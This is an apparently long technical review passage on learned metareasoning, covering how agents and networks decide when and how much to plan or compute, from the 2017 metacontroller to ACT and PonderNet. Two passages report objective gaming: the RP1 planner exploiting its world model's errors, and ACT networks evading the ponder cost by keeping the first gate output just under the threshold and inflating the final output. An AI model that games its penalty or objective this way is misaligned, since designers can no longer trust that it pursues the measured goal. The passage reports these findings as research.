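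The metacontroller beat the best fixed agents even when pondering carried little or no penalty and there was almost nothing to gain by saving computation, so only part of its advantage comes from spending computation where it is most useful. A fixed agent always fires the last thrust it proposed. If it finds a good thrust after three steps but has to take eight, it must keep proposing that thrust until the end. Hamrick and colleagues believe this made the agents with many steps harder to train. A fixed agent that could fire the best thrust it had tested might have closed part of the gap.

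### Over-pondering and other failures

The metacontroller needed a reasonably good world model. With the simple network as its only expert, it performed poorly on the five-planet task, and its results varied widely between training runs.

Letting the manager choose between experts brought little benefit. Hamrick and colleagues gave it both the interaction network and the simple network, and trained it with many combinations of penalties for using them. The manager learned to use the more reliable interaction network most of the time, except in a few cases where its penalty was much higher than the simple network's. But only 9% of the trained versions achieved a lower total loss than the best fixed agent.

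They partly blame the entropy bonus, an extra training reward for keeping choices uncertain, which they had added because the controller and the manager learn at the same time. Early in training, the controller's proposals are bad whether or not the agent ponders, so pondering increases the total loss without improving the result. The manager then learns to act immediately, and the controller never gets the practice that would make pondering worthwhile. This is one form of collapse, which a later section covers with other training failures.

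The bonus prevented this, but it also rewarded the manager for sometimes pondering when it shouldn't and for sometimes using the less reliable expert. When the penalty for pondering is very high, the best policy is to act at once every time, but that policy has zero entropy and so earns no bonus.

A simple calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose the manager chooses once between acting now and pondering once more, and pondering would increase the total loss by d. If the bonus is β times the entropy, the manager does best in training by pondering with probability

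1 / (1 + e^(d/β))

Hamrick and colleagues set the strength of the bonus, β, to 0.2. At that setting, a manager facing a penalty of 0.25 for a useless imagination step would still take the step 22% of the time. With a penalty of 0.05, it would take the step 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected from choosing at random. The bonus was as large as most of the penalties the manager was supposed to respond to. Hamrick and colleagues proposed reducing the bonus to zero as training proceeds, but did not test this remedy.

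### Planning more than one action

The metacontroller acts only once, but most tasks require a series of actions. In those tasks, the agent must decide how far ahead to imagine as well as how often. Pascanu and colleagues extended the design to such tasks with an agent called the Imagination-based Planner.

It has the same kinds of parts and the same split of training signals: only the manager pays for imagination, while the controller and memory learn from the task loss alone. The difference is that the agent returns to the loop after each real action. It can also continue from an outcome it has imagined, and the study compares three ways of doing so:

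- In one-step imagination, every imagined action starts from the real current state. The agent compares alternatives for its next action but looks no further.
- In n-step imagination, every imagined action starts from the latest imagined state. The agent follows a single line of actions into the future.
- In tree imagination, the manager chooses where to continue from. The full version allows any state imagined since the last real action, but the version tested on the spaceship could only extend the current line or go back to the real state.

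In the new spaceship task, the ship could fire its thrusters up to three times. Strong thrusts incurred a fuel penalty, and random noise made their effects less predictable. The agent with one-step imagination often used its first two actions to reach open space, away from the planets' complicated gravity, and its last to head for the mothership. When imagination carried no penalty, the task loss fell as the agent was allowed more imagination steps.

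Pascanu and colleagues then trained agents under a range of penalties per imagination step, allowing at most two steps before each of three actions. As the penalty rose, the average number of imagination steps fell smoothly to zero, and the task loss rose. This is how an agent that weighs computation against reward should behave. However, the comparison included no agents with a fixed number of steps, so it does not establish whether the manager imagined at the right moments or only imagined less.

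At the other end of the range, agents that were penalized very little for imagining used fewer than their six permitted steps. Pascanu and colleagues attribute this to a small entropy bonus. The bonus therefore makes agents imagine too much when they should always act, and too little when they should always imagine.

To compare the three strategies, the study set the penalty for each imagination step to zero before the first action and raised it by 0.5 after each action. The ship starts between 0.6 and 1 unit from its target, and the task loss is the final distance plus a fuel penalty. One imagination step before the second action therefore adds as much loss as missing the target by half a unit, so this schedule favors planning the whole route at the start. N-step imagination did better than one-step, as expected with such a schedule. Tree imagination did better than both, and its lead was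 larger when the agent could take more imagination steps.

A second experiment used small mazes in which the goal could be in any of several places. The agent kept a single set of action values for each maze, wherever the goal was, so without imagination its best strategy was to head for the nearest possible position. Imagination let it find out where the goal was. Some mazes required looking several moves ahead, which one-step imagination cannot do. Others had four possible goals, and an agent following a single imagined line could not go back to check another. The manager with tree imagination learned to adapt its search to the maze, and its average reward was about 25% closer to the optimum than with either simpler strategy. All three had the same budget of four imagination steps before each move, so the experiment tested how to choose what to imagine rather than when to stop.

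The mazes also revealed a weakness of the restricted tree. To explore a second route that shared its first few moves with one already imagined, the agent had to go back to the start and imagine those moves again, using one step for each.

Both studies left large parts of the problem untested. The spaceship agents received the exact positions and masses of the objects, so they did not have to learn a world model from images. The maze agents had a perfect model. The spaceship tasks involved at most three real actions, which gave errors in the world model little chance to build up. The manager also did not receive the penalty for computation as an input, so an agent would ponder just as much if the penalty were raised after training, and each new penalty required a new agent.

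### Later agents that plan by imagination

Later agents planned over longer tasks and used world models learned from text or images, but most were not penalized for computation as the 2017 agents were. The penalty can also be lost time. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, trained a small recurrent network, one that carries information forward from step to step, to navigate changing mazes. At each step, the network either moved or performed a rollout, simulating up to eight moves with a world model it had learned.

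The network earned a reward every time it reached the goal during a 20-second episode. Each move took 400 milliseconds of that time and each rollout, or imagined trial, took 120 milliseconds, so rollouts left less time to earn rewards even though they carried no explicit penalty. An agent that reaches the goal every two seconds earns half a reward per second, so it forgoes about 0.06 of a reward with each rollout. This implicit penalty adjusts itself, because an agent that earns rewards faster forgoes more in the same amount of time.

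After training, the network chose a rollout in about 30% of its steps, mostly when it was far from the goal or had just started a new route. It collected fewer rewards when rollouts were prevented, and also when their number stayed the same but their timing was shuffled. The shuffling test isolates the value of timing more directly than the 2017 comparisons because it changes neither the trained network nor the amount of computation. Jensen and colleagues also found that the network tended to perform rollouts in situations where human players paused to think, although the correlation was weak, at 0.19.

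The closest recent successor to the metacontroller is *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a language model to carry out tasks in text, such as finding a plate in a simulated house, washing it and putting it away. Before each action, the agent chooses how many steps to imagine in a text world model, from zero up to a limit of five in the household tasks. Each imagined step reduces its reward by an explicit penalty of λ = 0.2.

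The agent does not have to discover the value of imagination from nothing. Before reinforcement learning begins, the training procedure works through examples of expert behaviour and labels each one with a number of imagined steps k. It picks the k that maximises

log p(expert's action | k imagined steps) − λk

At λ = 0.2, another imagined step has to raise the probability the model gives the expert's action by at least 22%, for instance from 0.50 to 0.61. The agent first learns to predict these labels, and then reinforcement learning adjusts its choices. Hamrick and colleagues addressed the same early-training problem with an entropy bonus instead of this starting point, although Liu and colleagues also use a small bonus.

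In the household tasks, the trained agent succeeded 88.57% of the time, compared with 71.42% without the reinforcement learning stage. That stage trains the agent's actions as well as its choice of lookahead, so the 17-point gain does not measure the value of choosing when to imagine. Two other comparisons come closer to measuring that value. The agent did better than versions that always imagined the same number of steps and a version of a simpler agent that chose the number at random. It also used less computation than long fixed lookahead.

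The penalty of 0.2 per imagined step seems very high, however. If a success earns a reward of 1, an agent that imagines one step before each of the eight actions in an average household task loses 1.6. An agent that fully optimised this reward would hardly ever imagine, yet the trained agent's imagination used about a fifth of the extra tokens that maximum lookahead would have needed. Much of this behaviour may therefore come from the labels rather than from the penalty in the reinforcement learning stage.

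Inaccurate predictions give an agent with a learned world model another reason to stop imagining, besides saving computation. Liu and colleagues found that predictions became less accurate the further ahead the agent looked. Among agents with fixed lookahead, the success rate peaked at three imagined steps and then fell, even though it does not count the computation used for imagining. *When and How Much to Imagine* (2026) reports a similar problem in questions about the layout of a visual scene. Imagining extra views for every question wastes computation, and some of the views are misleading. Its remedy is a gating policy that decides when to call a separate visual world model. The classical guarantee that more information cannot hurt on average does not apply to an agent that trusts a faulty world model.

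An agent can also learn to imagine selectively without being penalized for imagining. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) uses a single model that proposes actions and generates images of their outcomes. One of its test environments is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. After training on examples with two boxes, the model solved 40% of puzzles with four boxes while seeing the real board only once every five moves. A similar model trained to plan without images solved 2%. Replacing the imagined images with blank ones cut the success rate from 40% to 1%, so the model was using what it imagined, not just benefiting from extra processing.

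Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for solving puzzles, with no deduction for the images it generated. Before this stage, only 32% of the second plans the model imagined followed a failed first plan. Afterwards, all of them did. The model also examined more alternative moves, and did so more often at points where a wrong move would make the puzzle unsolvable, without generating more images in total. Training may have removed second plans after apparent successes because they added little benefit and could introduce mistakes. But without a penalty for each imagination step, training doesn't discourage steps that improve an agent's chances only slightly.

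Other agents learn what to imagine but not how much. *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) inserts a fixed number of imaginary steps before each real one. The agent chooses which actions to try and when to return to the starting point, much as in the Imagination-based Planner's restricted tree. However, the agent cannot stop imagining early.

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, reduce computation by making each imagination step more useful. Their planner, RP1, works with world models trained on images. It imagines the result of a whole series of actions (a rollout), uses a learned rule to improve the series, and repeats. It always uses nine rollouts per decision, with no penalty for computation and no learned rule for when to stop. A standard method that samples many random plans and refines the best ones needs 9,000. On a task in which a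 robot arm moves a cube a short distance, RP1 succeeded 92.7% of the time with one of the two world models tested, against 80.0% for the standard method at its best. Although RP1 used a thousandth of the rollouts, it was only 13 times faster when planning for one robot and 67 times faster when planning for 50, because a graphics processor can run many of the standard method's rollouts at once.

RP1 also learned to exploit errors in its world model. One model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the gripper missed it, and the planner produced plans that relied on this. Sommer and Schilling reduced the problem by running the trained planner, retraining the world model on the results and then retraining the planner. This raised the success rate from 92.7% to 95.0%. More rollouts in the faulty model would not have helped, because they would all have predicted the same impossible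 grasp.

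## How do agents learn when to plan while the world moves on?

For most of the agents in the previous section, the world did not change while they planned, and their designers set the penalty for each imagination step. In many real tasks, how much reward an agent loses by stopping to think depends on where it is and what is happening around it. A robot that stops to plan in a radioactive room absorbs radiation the whole time, though it might plan safely a few metres further on. Such an agent has to decide when and where to plan as well as how much. It may do best to set off with a rough plan and work out the details on the way.

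### Planning as an action in the world

Lin and colleagues formalized this problem by adding an action called NOP ("no operation"), during which the agent only runs its planning algorithm for a fixed period. Like any other action, NOP carries a penalty and can change the state of the world. In one task the agent stays put while it plans, and in another the wind moves it. At every step the agent either takes NOP or carries out the action its current plan recommends. If it acts and later returns to planning, the algorithm resumes where it stopped. This gives a metalevel MDP whose states combine the agent's situation in the world with its planner's internal state.

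The agent tries to reach a goal with the smallest total penalty for planning and moving. The designer does not have to choose a separate λ, because the task already defines a penalty for planning in every state.

Solving this metalevel MDP exactly is impractical, so Lin and colleagues use the myopic rule, which assumes that the agent will plan for at most one more period. They still need to predict how much that period would improve the plan. Their planner, BRTDP (bounded real-time dynamic programming), keeps a lower and an upper bound on the cost of reaching the goal after each possible action. It recommends the action with the lowest upper bound, and further planning can only lower the upper bounds. To predict the next drop in each upper bound, the method assumes that every value between zero and the size of the last drop is equally likely.

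Suppose the upper bound on the cost of action A fell by 2 in the last planning period, to 20, and the bound for action B fell by 8, to 22. The better of the method's two versions assumes that both bounds will next fall by the same random fraction ρ of their last drop, to 20 − 2ρ and 22 − 8ρ, with ρ uniform between 0 and 1. B's bound falls below A's if ρ is above one third, so another period of planning has a two-thirds chance of changing the agent's choice. Averaged over ρ, the expected cost is 19 if the agent keeps to A and 17.67 if it takes whichever action has the lower bound after that period. If the agent stays in place while it plans, another period is worthwhile when NOP costs less than the difference, 1.33. If the agent drifts while it plans, the method does the same calculation for the places where it might end up.

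The other version lets each bound fall independently. In practice the bounds tend to fall together, so this version overestimates the chance that thinking will change the ranking, and it did worse.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 100 by 100 squares with winds that helped or hindered the agent. When the agent stayed in place to think, the method beat the best of the simpler rules at every penalty for thinking and acting they tried, although only those rules had parameters to tune. In another version of the grid, thinking or acting on the starting square carried a penalty of 100, about ten times the penalty elsewhere. The agent planned there for one initial period, then moved off the square before planning further.

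The method gained little in a world where the wind blew the agent away from the goal while it thought. The best approach there was to plan for one to three periods at the start and then keep moving. But the method needs a previous drop in the bounds to extrapolate from, so the agent always plans for a period on a square that has none. Meanwhile, the wind could carry it to another such square, where it had to plan again. Occasional runs in which the agent got stuck like this made the method's average performance poor. The method did much better when a row of favourable wind gave the agent a way to recover.

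Lin and colleagues tried predicting several periods ahead, which should correct the myopic rule's tendency to undervalue thinking. Each prediction built on the errors of the one before, and performance was poor.

### Learning how plans improve with time

An agent can instead learn from experience how much planning tends to help. A performance profile predicts the quality of a planner's current solution from the time spent. Earlier work with learned profiles assumed that the agent always knows how good its current plan is. This is true when the plan is a path with a known length, but when actions have uncertain results, the agent needs further computation to work out how well a plan will do on average.

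In *Stop! Planner Time*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2024) trained a metalevel policy that works without this knowledge. The agent plans for up to 20 periods, then carries out its plan to the end without planning again. Each period costs λ, which is constant within a problem but ranges from 0 to 10 across problems. The policy receives statistics from the planner, features of the problem such as how often actions fail, and λ. It learns from the cost of the plans the agent carries out.

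In one of the two test domains, the agent dives for treasure and has to navigate the sea floor. Planning longer can shorten the route to a treasure, which helps a little, or reveal a better treasure, which helps a lot, so the gains come in jumps rather than shrinking steadily. The myopic rule, which looks only one period ahead, would have failed because BRTDP nearly always needed more than one period to produce any plan. The agent would have seen no improvement from planning and acted at once. Budd and colleagues therefore left Lin's method out of the comparison.

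The experiments compared two ways of estimating the quality of the current plan. The midpoint between BRTDP's bounds takes almost no computation, but it is inaccurate early on, when the bounds are far apart, and the agent using it tended to stop too soon. Simulating the plan gave an accurate estimate but increased the computation in each period of thinking by 50–100%, and the agent using it learned to stop very early every time. The policy that inferred quality from the planner's statistics had the lowest average cost in both domains. In the second domain, a race track, it did almost equally well without those statistics, so the problem features and the elapsed time evidently provided most of the information there.

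Because λ was an input, one trained policy could work across a range of λ values. When λ was higher, the policy stopped earlier and switched the planner to faster, less careful settings. The 2017 metacontroller needed a new agent for each value.

### Choosing where to plan

Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026), in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, brought the learned policy and the NOP action together. Their agent can plan at any point along its route, and a planning period costs whatever waiting costs in the current state. The metalevel policy receives three kinds of information:

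- the state of the world, such as the agent's position and speed;
- statistics from the planner, such as its current estimates of cost;
- features of the problem as a whole, such as how often actions fail.

The agent then chooses "plan", with a setting that trades speed against care, or "act", which carries out one step of the current plan. The planner's statistics include its estimate of the total cost of waiting one period and then continuing to the goal. Unlike the immediate cost of waiting, this estimate includes the risk of drifting somewhere worse. Replacing it with the immediate cost raised the agent's excess cost (defined below) by 10% on the race track, where a car can keep rolling while its driver plans.

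Budd and colleagues trained a deep Q-network policy on 10,000 randomly generated problems and tested it on 1,000 others. They used two domains. The race track has two finish lines, and an obstacle may block the nearer one. The agent finds out only by trying to drive through. The best approach is to make a simple plan to reach the possible obstacle, then work out the harder route to the other line only if the way is blocked. In the radiation world, the agent crosses a map where radiation levels vary and tries to limit its total exposure, including exposure while planning.

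The comparison uses excess cost, which is an agent's cost minus the cost of a perfect plan that required no computation. The table gives each method's average excess cost as a multiple of the new agent's.

| Method | Race track | Radiation world |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, plans anywhere | 1 | 1 |
| Learned, plans only at the start | 1.30 | 2.9 |
| Myopic rule of Lin and colleagues | 1.37 | 2.4 |
| Best fixed ratio of planning to acting | 1.51 | about the same as planning only at the start |

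The myopic rule accounts for the high loss of reward from planning on the current square, but not for the fact that planning will soon lose less. The agent that plans only at the start can't wait to plan on a safer square, even if it has information about one. In one run, the new agent planned for four periods at the start, waited until it reached a low-radiation square to plan for longer, and then planned only once more on a path of 80 steps.

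The advantage in the radiation world comes almost entirely from choosing where to plan, since the agent did about as well without control over the planner's settings. On the race track, removing that control made the agent 18% worse, though still significantly better than the myopic rule, so part of the 37% gap there comes from controlling the settings. Budd and colleagues also designed both domains to favor planning along the way, so the gaps would probably be smaller in tasks where the penalty for planning varies less. Their agent needs thousands of representative problems to learn from, whereas Lin's method needs none.

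A planner's full internal state is far too large to learn from, which is why the policy works from summaries. Budd and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can cost. Suppose that whenever two situations share the same summary, the long-run cost of each choice differs between them by at most ε. The best policy based on summaries then costs at most

2 ε C_max H²

more than the best policy with full information. C_max is the highest cost of any single step, and H is an upper limit on the expected number of steps to the goal.

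This limit is very loose. With C_max = 1, H = 100 and ε = 0.01, the limit on extra cost is 200, although an agent that needs at most 100 steps on average has an expected total cost of at most 100. The limit would be informative here only if ε were below 0.005, and Budd and colleagues acknowledge that ε is hard to estimate. The proof also concerns the best possible policy for the summaries, which a deep Q-network may not find. They treat the result mainly as advice to choose summary features that distinguish situations calling for different choices.

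Separating the metalevel policy from the planner creates another weakness. The policy cannot send the agent to a safe place to think just off the route. The planner looks for the best path to the goal, so it won't add a detour through a square just because the agent loses little reward by thinking there.

### Reacting or planning

Many agents can also act without planning, using a neural network that maps what they observe directly to an action. This is fast but may go wrong in situations unlike those the network learned from. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained a policy to choose at each decision between such a network and a planner that looks a short, medium or long way ahead. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) gives a language-model agent a similar choice, with a penalty for the tokens its plans use.

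In Labiosa and Hanna's setup, each action takes one unit of time, and planning k steps ahead takes another λk units, with λ = 0.5. A ten-step plan therefore takes 15 units, five to plan and ten to carry out. The agent carries out the whole plan without reconsidering it. After a reactive action, which takes one unit, the agent can choose again immediately.

The reactive part consists of four networks that imitate the planner on half of the tasks, leaving the other half unfamiliar. Their disagreement helps show whether the current situation is familiar. For continuous movements, the measure is the variance among the four proposed actions. For a fixed set of actions, it is the entropy of the networks' averaged prediction, which is also high when all four are equally unsure.

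The choosing policy takes as input this uncertainty score, the distance to the goal and its own previous choice, each for the last four decisions. It does not receive observations of the world directly. If it did, it would have the same problem as the reactive networks in unfamiliar territory.

The table gives the average return, which is minus the total time, so values closer to zero are better. Box Push is a small Sokoban-like puzzle. In DoorKey, the agent must find a key to open a door, and in Fetch, it steers a robot arm around obstacles.

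| Task | Learned choice | Always react | Always short | Always medium | Always long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push | **−24.3** | −133.0 | −306.1 | −44.7 | −59.8 |
| DoorKey | **−25.1** | −135.2 | −126.7 | −27.2 | −32.0 |
| Fetch | **−12.2** | −132.4 | −51.0 | −70.7 | −30.0 |
| Maze | **−19.3** | −56.2 | −89.6 | −37.8 | −24.5 |
| Navigation | **−39.6** | −140.8 | −41.2 | −45.4 | −46.9 |

The learned choice was fastest in every task, but by very different margins. In Navigation, the best fixed choice was only 4% slower. In Box Push and Fetch, the learned choice saved more than a third of the fixed planners' time. A planned step takes 1.5 units and a reactive step takes one, so replacing complete plans with equally good reactions can save at most a third. The fixed planners must also have lost time in other ways, perhaps by looking further ahead than the goal or failing to find a route.

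The comparison leaves out one obvious rival, a hand-written rule that plans whenever the uncertainty score passes a threshold. Labiosa and Hanna did, however, remove the policy's inputs one at a time:

| Task | All inputs | No distance | No history | No previous choice | No uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push | −24.3 | **−20.9** | −110.7 | −36.3 | −73.9 |
| DoorKey | **−25.1** | −34.3 | −26.1 | −29.1 | −27.9 |
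| Fetch | −12.2 | −12.5 | −21.1 | **−12.1** | −16.1 |
| Maze | −19.3 | −19.7 | **−19.1** | −19.3 | −25.0 |
| Navigation | −39.6 | −41.2 | −40.7 | **−37.9** | −41.2 |

They conclude that the history and the uncertainty score matter most, which is right on average. But Box Push accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the average loss from removing the history and more than three-quarters of the average loss from removing the uncertainty score. In DoorKey, the distance to the goal mattered more than either.

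Removing an input sometimes helped. Agents did better in Box Push without the distance and in Navigation without the previous choice. Extra information can't hurt an agent that makes the best use of it, so training didn't find the best policy in these two tasks. The distance may be misleading in Box Push because a player often has to walk away from the goal to get behind a box.

When λ rose from 0.1 to 5, the agent planned less often, but the mix of short, medium and long plans stayed roughly the same. Labiosa and Hanna infer that it learned when to plan but not how long to plan. Their penalty for planning may be partly responsible. Because it is proportional to depth, one ten-step plan incurs the same penalty as two five-step plans, whatever λ is. Raising λ therefore makes all planning less attractive without favouring short plans over long ones, except when a long plan would overshoot the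 goal. In a real search, the work often grows much faster than the depth, so a penalty based on the number of positions examined, which they mention as an alternative, might have produced a different pattern.

Random disturbances did shift agents from long plans toward reactive choices. When disturbances affected one action in ten, long plans fell from roughly 20% of choices to 5%, and reactive choices rose from about 45% to 70%. The longer an agent follows a plan without observing its surroundings, the more likely a disturbance is to throw it off course.

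In a final experiment, the reactive networks kept learning from the planner's actions during training. As the networks improved, the uncertainty score fell in the three tasks tested, and the agent gradually stopped planning altogether.

### Acting while the planner runs

The agents described so far either act or plan at any given moment. Real systems can often do both at once, with quick reactions controlling the body while a slower process works on a better move, but that move then arrives late. *System Switch* (2026) used a real-time game in which a language model planned from a view of the game that was typically 9 to 29 seconds old.

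Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, trained an agent to choose its own delay in Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake. At each decision, the agent picks a delay of k frames, from one to four. A fast network controls the first k − 1 frames while a tree search runs in the background, and the agent plays the search's move on the last frame. The search first simulates the fast network's moves, so it plans for the situation in which its own move will take effect. There is no λ, but waiting too long lowers the agent's score because a ghost catches it or a Tetris piece lands in the wrong place.

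The team first trained the planner and froze it, then trained a small network, the gate, to choose k. Running the gate takes far less time than a search, so deciding how long to think adds almost no delay. They also ran tests on two board games, Hex and Go, in which the position doesn't change while a player thinks, but that player's clock runs down. A player that runs out of time must rely on the fast network alone.

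| Game | Learned gate | Best fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man (score) | 2370 | 2149 |
| Tetris (score) | 45.6 | 27.6 |
| Snake (score) | 16.54 | 14.91 |
| Speed Hex (expected result) | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Speed Go (expected result) | 0.59 | 0.51 |

The three video games isolate the effect of timing because the search always runs 32 simulations per frame. An agent that waits four frames does no more computing per frame than one that waits a single frame, so the gate's advantage comes from choosing when to wait. An agent that chose k at random did worse than agents using any fixed k.

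Muppidi and colleagues say the gate triggers deep planning when a situation is dangerous or constrained. That fits Tetris, where the agent reacted at once on nearly empty boards and searched longer on crowded ones. In Pac-Man it did the opposite, reacting at once when a ghost was close and searching longest when the nearest ghost was far away. A nearby ghost makes a good move more valuable, but it increases the harm from delay even more.

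The result also held outside the training simulation. When the game ran at nine frames per second on one graphics processor and the planner ran on another, the agent's scores stayed close to the simulated ones without retraining.

### Paying for each decision

An agent without a planner also computes each time it observes the world and picks an action. Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, tested whether an agent could learn to do this less often in Atari games. The usual deep Q-network (DQN) makes a decision every five frames, or 12 times a second. Their version chooses both an action and whether to hold it for 5, 10, 20 or 40 frames. Each decision subtracts λ from its reward, with no further penalty while it holds the action.

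Scores differ enormously between Atari games, so a single λ would be trivial in some games and crushing in others. Orenstein and colleagues set it separately for each game:

λ = G / T

Here G is the ordinary DQN's total score and T is the number of time steps it took to earn it. Each decision therefore subtracts DQN's average score per time step from the agent's score. If a time step is one frame, as in the paper's formula for the decision rate, an agent that played like DQN and decided every five frames would lose a fifth of its score. A designer could double or halve λ to penalize computation more or less.

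The rule makes experiments comparable, but it requires first training an agent without a penalty for decisions. It also ties the penalty to how well that agent plays, so the penalty is tiny where DQN earns almost no reward. Orenstein and colleagues expect a real application to use an actual trade-off. Their example is a controller that turns a solar panel towards the sun. The controller's computing uses some of the electricity the panel produces, so its reward can be the energy left over.

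Across 46 games, the agent averaged 3.6 decisions a second instead of 12 and scored higher than DQN in 75% of the games. Its score was 487% higher than DQN's in the best case, Amidar, and 30% lower in the worst, Demon Attack.

Surprisingly, the agent with less control played better, and Orenstein and colleagues are cautious about explaining why. Holding an action for longer can itself help learning, because it links actions to their delayed rewards and makes exploration less aimless. Both agents also trained for 40 million decisions, which did not give them the same amount of play. DQN saw 200 million frames, while an agent that made 3.6 decisions a second throughout training would see about 670 million. To separate these effects from that of the penalty on decisions, it would have helped to run all the games with an agent that could hold its actions but faced no penalty.

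The lower decision rate is easier to attribute to λ. Orenstein and colleagues varied λ from 0.1 to 10 times its usual value in three games, and the agent decided less often as λ rose. High values of λ also lowered the score in Breakout and Asterix but hardly changed it in Pong, so most of DQN's decisions in Pong seem to have been unnecessary.

The trained agent varied how often it made decisions during a game, rather than slowing down throughout. In Pong, it made more decisions just before the ball reached its paddle and fewer once the ball was on its way back. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, it decided more often once the ball had sped up and the paddle had shrunk, and less often while the ball was trapped behind the wall.

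Early in Breakout training, the agent had not yet learned to play, so its decisions earned almost nothing while each incurred a penalty of λ. The quickest way to raise its reward was to make fewer decisions, and it halved its decision rate within the first million. As it improved, precise control began to earn more reward and the rate rose again. The metacontroller had a similar problem early in training. In Pong, the agent instead learned to play well first and then reduced its decision rate.

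### What the agents know about the world

The Atari agent is the only one in this section that learns without a world model. It therefore can't act on a model's false predictions, but because it does no planning, it can save only the effort of deciding. Every planner in this section has an accurate model of its environment. Even on the race track, the planner knows in advance that there may be an unknown obstacle.

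A policy trained with a perfect model would never have encountered the misleading long-range predictions that hurt *Imagine-then-Plan*, so it would probably plan too much when given a learned model. Labiosa and Hanna's uncertainty score would not help, because it measures how familiar a situation is to the reactive networks and not how accurate the planner's model is. Their case for planning in unfamiliar situations relies on earlier evidence that learned world models generalise better than reactive policies.

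Muppidi and colleagues' method also depends on the model to predict where the game will be when the agent's move takes effect. An error in that prediction would spoil the move however good the search was. The problem would be worse for longer searches, which have to predict more frames. Muppidi and colleagues leave learned models to future work, though they cite one system, Dynamic Thinker, that decides when to imagine in a learned model. Budd and colleagues regard metareasoning with an uncertain model as largely an open problem. The one formal treatment they cite handles only small bandit problems, in which the agent never has to plan a sequence of actions.

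## How can a neural network learn how many processing steps to run?

Many of the agents described so far learned when to stop by trial and error, which is noisy because each run shows the result of only one stopping point. A network that works in repeated processing steps can be trained more smoothly. It produces an answer and a weight for that answer after every step, and training uses a weighted average over all the stopping points. Because this average changes smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can adjust them directly, without choosing a stopping point at random. However, training has to run steps that the network may later learn to skip.

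### Adaptive computation time

An ordinary recurrent network updates its internal state once for each input. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) describes a method, known as ACT, that lets the network repeat the update before moving to the next input.

After each step n, a halting gate outputs a number hₙ between 0 and 1. The network adds up these numbers and stops once the total reaches 0.99. Each step before the last gets a weight equal to its gate output. The last step gets the remainder R, so the weights sum to 1.

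Suppose the gate outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The running total is 0.2, then 0.7, then 1.7, so the network stops after the third step. The weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the final output is

0.2 y₁ + 0.5 y₂ + 0.3 y₃

where yₙ is the answer after step n. This assumes that a blend of several answers is itself a sensible answer. Graves expected the assumption to matter less as training went on, because the weight tends to gather on a single step.

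Without a price, the network tends to run as many steps as it can. Graves therefore added a ponder cost for each input:

total loss = task loss + λ(N + R)

where N is the number of steps. In the example, N + R is 3.3. The quantity Graves wanted to reduce was N, but N is a whole number that usually stays the same when the gate outputs change slightly, so it provides no useful gradient. R does change smoothly.

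### Why the ponder cost is awkward

The sum N + R still jumps whenever N changes. *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (2017) plots a case in which the second, third and fourth gate outputs are all one third. Ignoring the 0.01 margin, the ponder cost falls gradually from 4.33 to 4 as the first output rises from zero to one third. At that point the network needs one step fewer, and the cost drops at once to 3.33. Graves's training procedure treats N as constant, so the gradient doesn't include these drops.

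Raising the gate output of an early step moves weight from the last step's answer to the early step's. This may increase the task loss, but it reduces the penalty by λ for each unit of weight moved, however close the network is to saving a step. *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016), which applied ACT to the layers of image networks, notes that minimising the ponder cost raises every gate output before the last and so makes the network stop earlier.

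The last step's gate output gets no gradient. If the network stops after one step, that step is also the last, so neither the task loss nor the penalty can train the gate to continue on that input. Only training on other inputs can change the gate's behaviour there. Once the network stops after one step on every input, it gets no gradient that would make it run longer on any of them.

Graves found that networks could get around a penalty on the expected number of steps. They learned to set the first gate output just below the stopping threshold, which kept the expected number close to one but let them continue computing. They made the final output vector so large that it dominated the average despite its tiny weight.

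### How well ACT worked

Results depended heavily on λ. In Graves's parity task, the network had to tell whether a list of 64 numbers contained an odd or even number of ones. Without ACT, it was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With λ at 0.03 or below, the average error was under 5%. On a task that chained logical operations together, errors nearly disappeared when λ was at most 0.01. At higher values, the network took only one step per input and behaved like a network without ACT. At very low values, the number of steps varied widely even among training runs that solved the task.

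*PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) repeated the parity test with values of λ no higher than 0.02, all within the range that worked for Graves. The network learned the task with only a few of these values, and results varied greatly between runs. The learning rate was three times Graves's, so a good λ may also depend on other training settings.

Graves's parity result is evidence that taking more steps helps, but not necessarily that adapting the number of steps does, because the comparison network took only one step and no experiment included a network that always took, say, five. On a sorting task, ACT cut the error from about 12% to 6%, but the best networks used roughly nine times as much computation.

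The way networks distributed their steps is better evidence of adaptation. When adding numbers, the most efficient networks used about one step per digit. When predicting Wikipedia text one character at a time, a network used more steps at the spaces between words, and more still at commas and full stops. It did not use extra steps on random ID numbers, which more computation could not help it predict. However, ACT hardly improved its predictions overall. In the logic task, some networks broke the pattern by taking more than ten steps to evaluate a single operation, the easiest case.

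ACT is still in use. *RD-ViT* (He, 2026) applied it to a network that outlines heart structures in medical scans. The average number of steps fell from 2.6 to 1.4 during training. The network used three or four steps at the boundaries between structures and one or two in uniform regions.

### PonderNet

Banino and colleagues kept the halting gate but gave its output a different meaning. In PonderNet, hₙ is the probability of stopping at step n if the network has not stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at step n is therefore

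pₙ = hₙ × (1 − h₁) × … × (1 − hₙ₋₁)

The same three gate outputs as before now give a different result:

| Step | Gate output | Probability of reaching this step | Probability of stopping here | Weight under ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

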